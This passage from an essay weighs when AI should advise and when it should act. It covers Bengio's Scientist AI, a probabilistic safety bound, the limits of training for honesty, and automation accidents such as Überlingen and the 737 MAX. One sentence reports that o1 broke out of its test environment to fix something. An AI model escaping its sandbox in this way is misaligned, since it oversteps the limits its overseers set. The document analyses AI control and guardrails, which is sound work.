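The claim about speed is convincing for long tasks. A machine that takes two seconds per step finishes a 1,000-step task in 33 minutes. If a person also spends 30 seconds on each step, the task takes nearly nine hours. A machine ten times as fast would need about three minutes alone but still over eight hours with the person, so human involvement slows the work by a larger factor as machines get faster.

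The claim about intelligence is weaker, because a model can choose what to calculate without having any power outside its own computer. OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason by rewarding it for reasoning well. This greatly improved its answers in mathematics, although the first public version, released in September 2024, could not browse the web. However, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, notes that o1 broke out of its environment during a test to fix something that was not working. Training a better adviser may therefore also produce a model that can act once somebody gives it the means.

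Gwern's conclusion could be right without the claim about intelligence, since speed and low cost might be enough for agents to win. But it depends on the claim about competition, its weakest premise. Competition favours whoever makes more money after paying for mistakes. In the first payments example, a clerk saved the bank far more than she cost, so a rival that dismissed its clerks would be worse off. Courts do not compete for defendants, and a legislature can require every company in an industry to keep a person in charge.

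The premise is more convincing when someone else suffers from the mistakes, or when no authority can enforce a common rule, as between armies at war. Those who delegate can then gain a competitive advantage even if delegation does more harm than good overall.

So far, companies have let machines make more decisions while still using machines that only give advice. Google Maps still only advises most drivers, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. By default, Anthropic's programming agent now takes most steps without asking. In June 2026, 52% of surveyed financial firms reported using AI agents. But a firm would count as using agents whether they drafted memos for a manager or paid invoices unsupervised, so this figure does not show how much the firms let agents do on their own.

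### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a machine that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human aims and lies. When the proposed Scientist AI reads a statement X, it would instead record that "someone claimed X" and estimate separately whether X is true. Its training would also never reward it for what happens after people see its predictions. If it did, the system might learn to predict a bank run because the prediction would frighten customers into causing one.

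Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model. They group all the models that training might produce by how well they meet its objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply that share. Then

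probability of a dangerous model ≤ *C* × *R*

If one model in a billion were dangerous (*R*), and training made such models at most 1,000 times as common (*C*), the risk would be no more than one in a million. These figures are invented, and the paper does not measure *R* or *C*. It argues that *R* is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards those answers for their consequences. Both claims are plausible, but the guarantee depends on them.

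The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or agents that people build around the model. Such agents would be fairly easy to build. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, and have another program carry out the answers.

It is also hard to train a model to be honest by rewarding good answers. Friedl (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a model's behaviour alone can never guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct. A model that says what it believes and one that says what its trainers would believe give the same answers whenever the trainers know the truth. The theorem does not rule out a high probability of success, and it does not apply to methods that examine the inside of a model.

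LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Scientist AI's first job will be to check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block any that seem too dangerous. A program that blocks actions without waiting for a person is doing more than giving advice, even if its predictions are honest. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and other controls.

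### When people should let the machine decide

Limiting a machine to advice can also lead to deaths if people reject good advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two systems communicate so that they do not send both crews the same way.

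The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb. They kept descending, as the controller had instructed, while the cargo crew descended on their own TCAS's instruction. The planes collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

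German investigators found that the international rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew did not simply ignore a clear rule. Pilots must now normally follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. In most aircraft they still fly the manoeuvre themselves, but since 2009 some Airbus autopilots have been able to do it for them. The collision therefore shows that a machine's advice should sometimes override a person's, but not that the machine must always carry out that advice itself.

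Some machines have long acted without waiting for a person's approval. Many British trains brake automatically if the driver passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. In 1999, before this equipment was widespread, a driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and caused a collision that killed 31 people. Household safety switches cut the power within a fraction of a second if current leaks, perhaps through someone's body. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when certain measurements leave their safe range.

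These machines do one narrow job, so engineers can say exactly when they should act and test how often they fail. There is often too little time to ask a person, as with some cyberattacks. Their default action is also fairly safe. A train that brakes unnecessarily delays its passengers, and a safety switch that trips by mistake cuts the power to a house. The default can still be dangerous, as when a train stops in a burning tunnel.

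Giving a machine a narrow job does not by itself make it safe. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. This was not a safe default, especially close to the ground, and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings led to two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, that killed 346 people.

By these standards, a bank has a much better case for letting a tested program hold suspicious payments than for letting it send large ones. Scientist AI's planned role as a guardrail falls between these two cases. Blocking an action is often a safe default, but the system would have to recognise many kinds of harm, and nobody yet knows how often it would fail.
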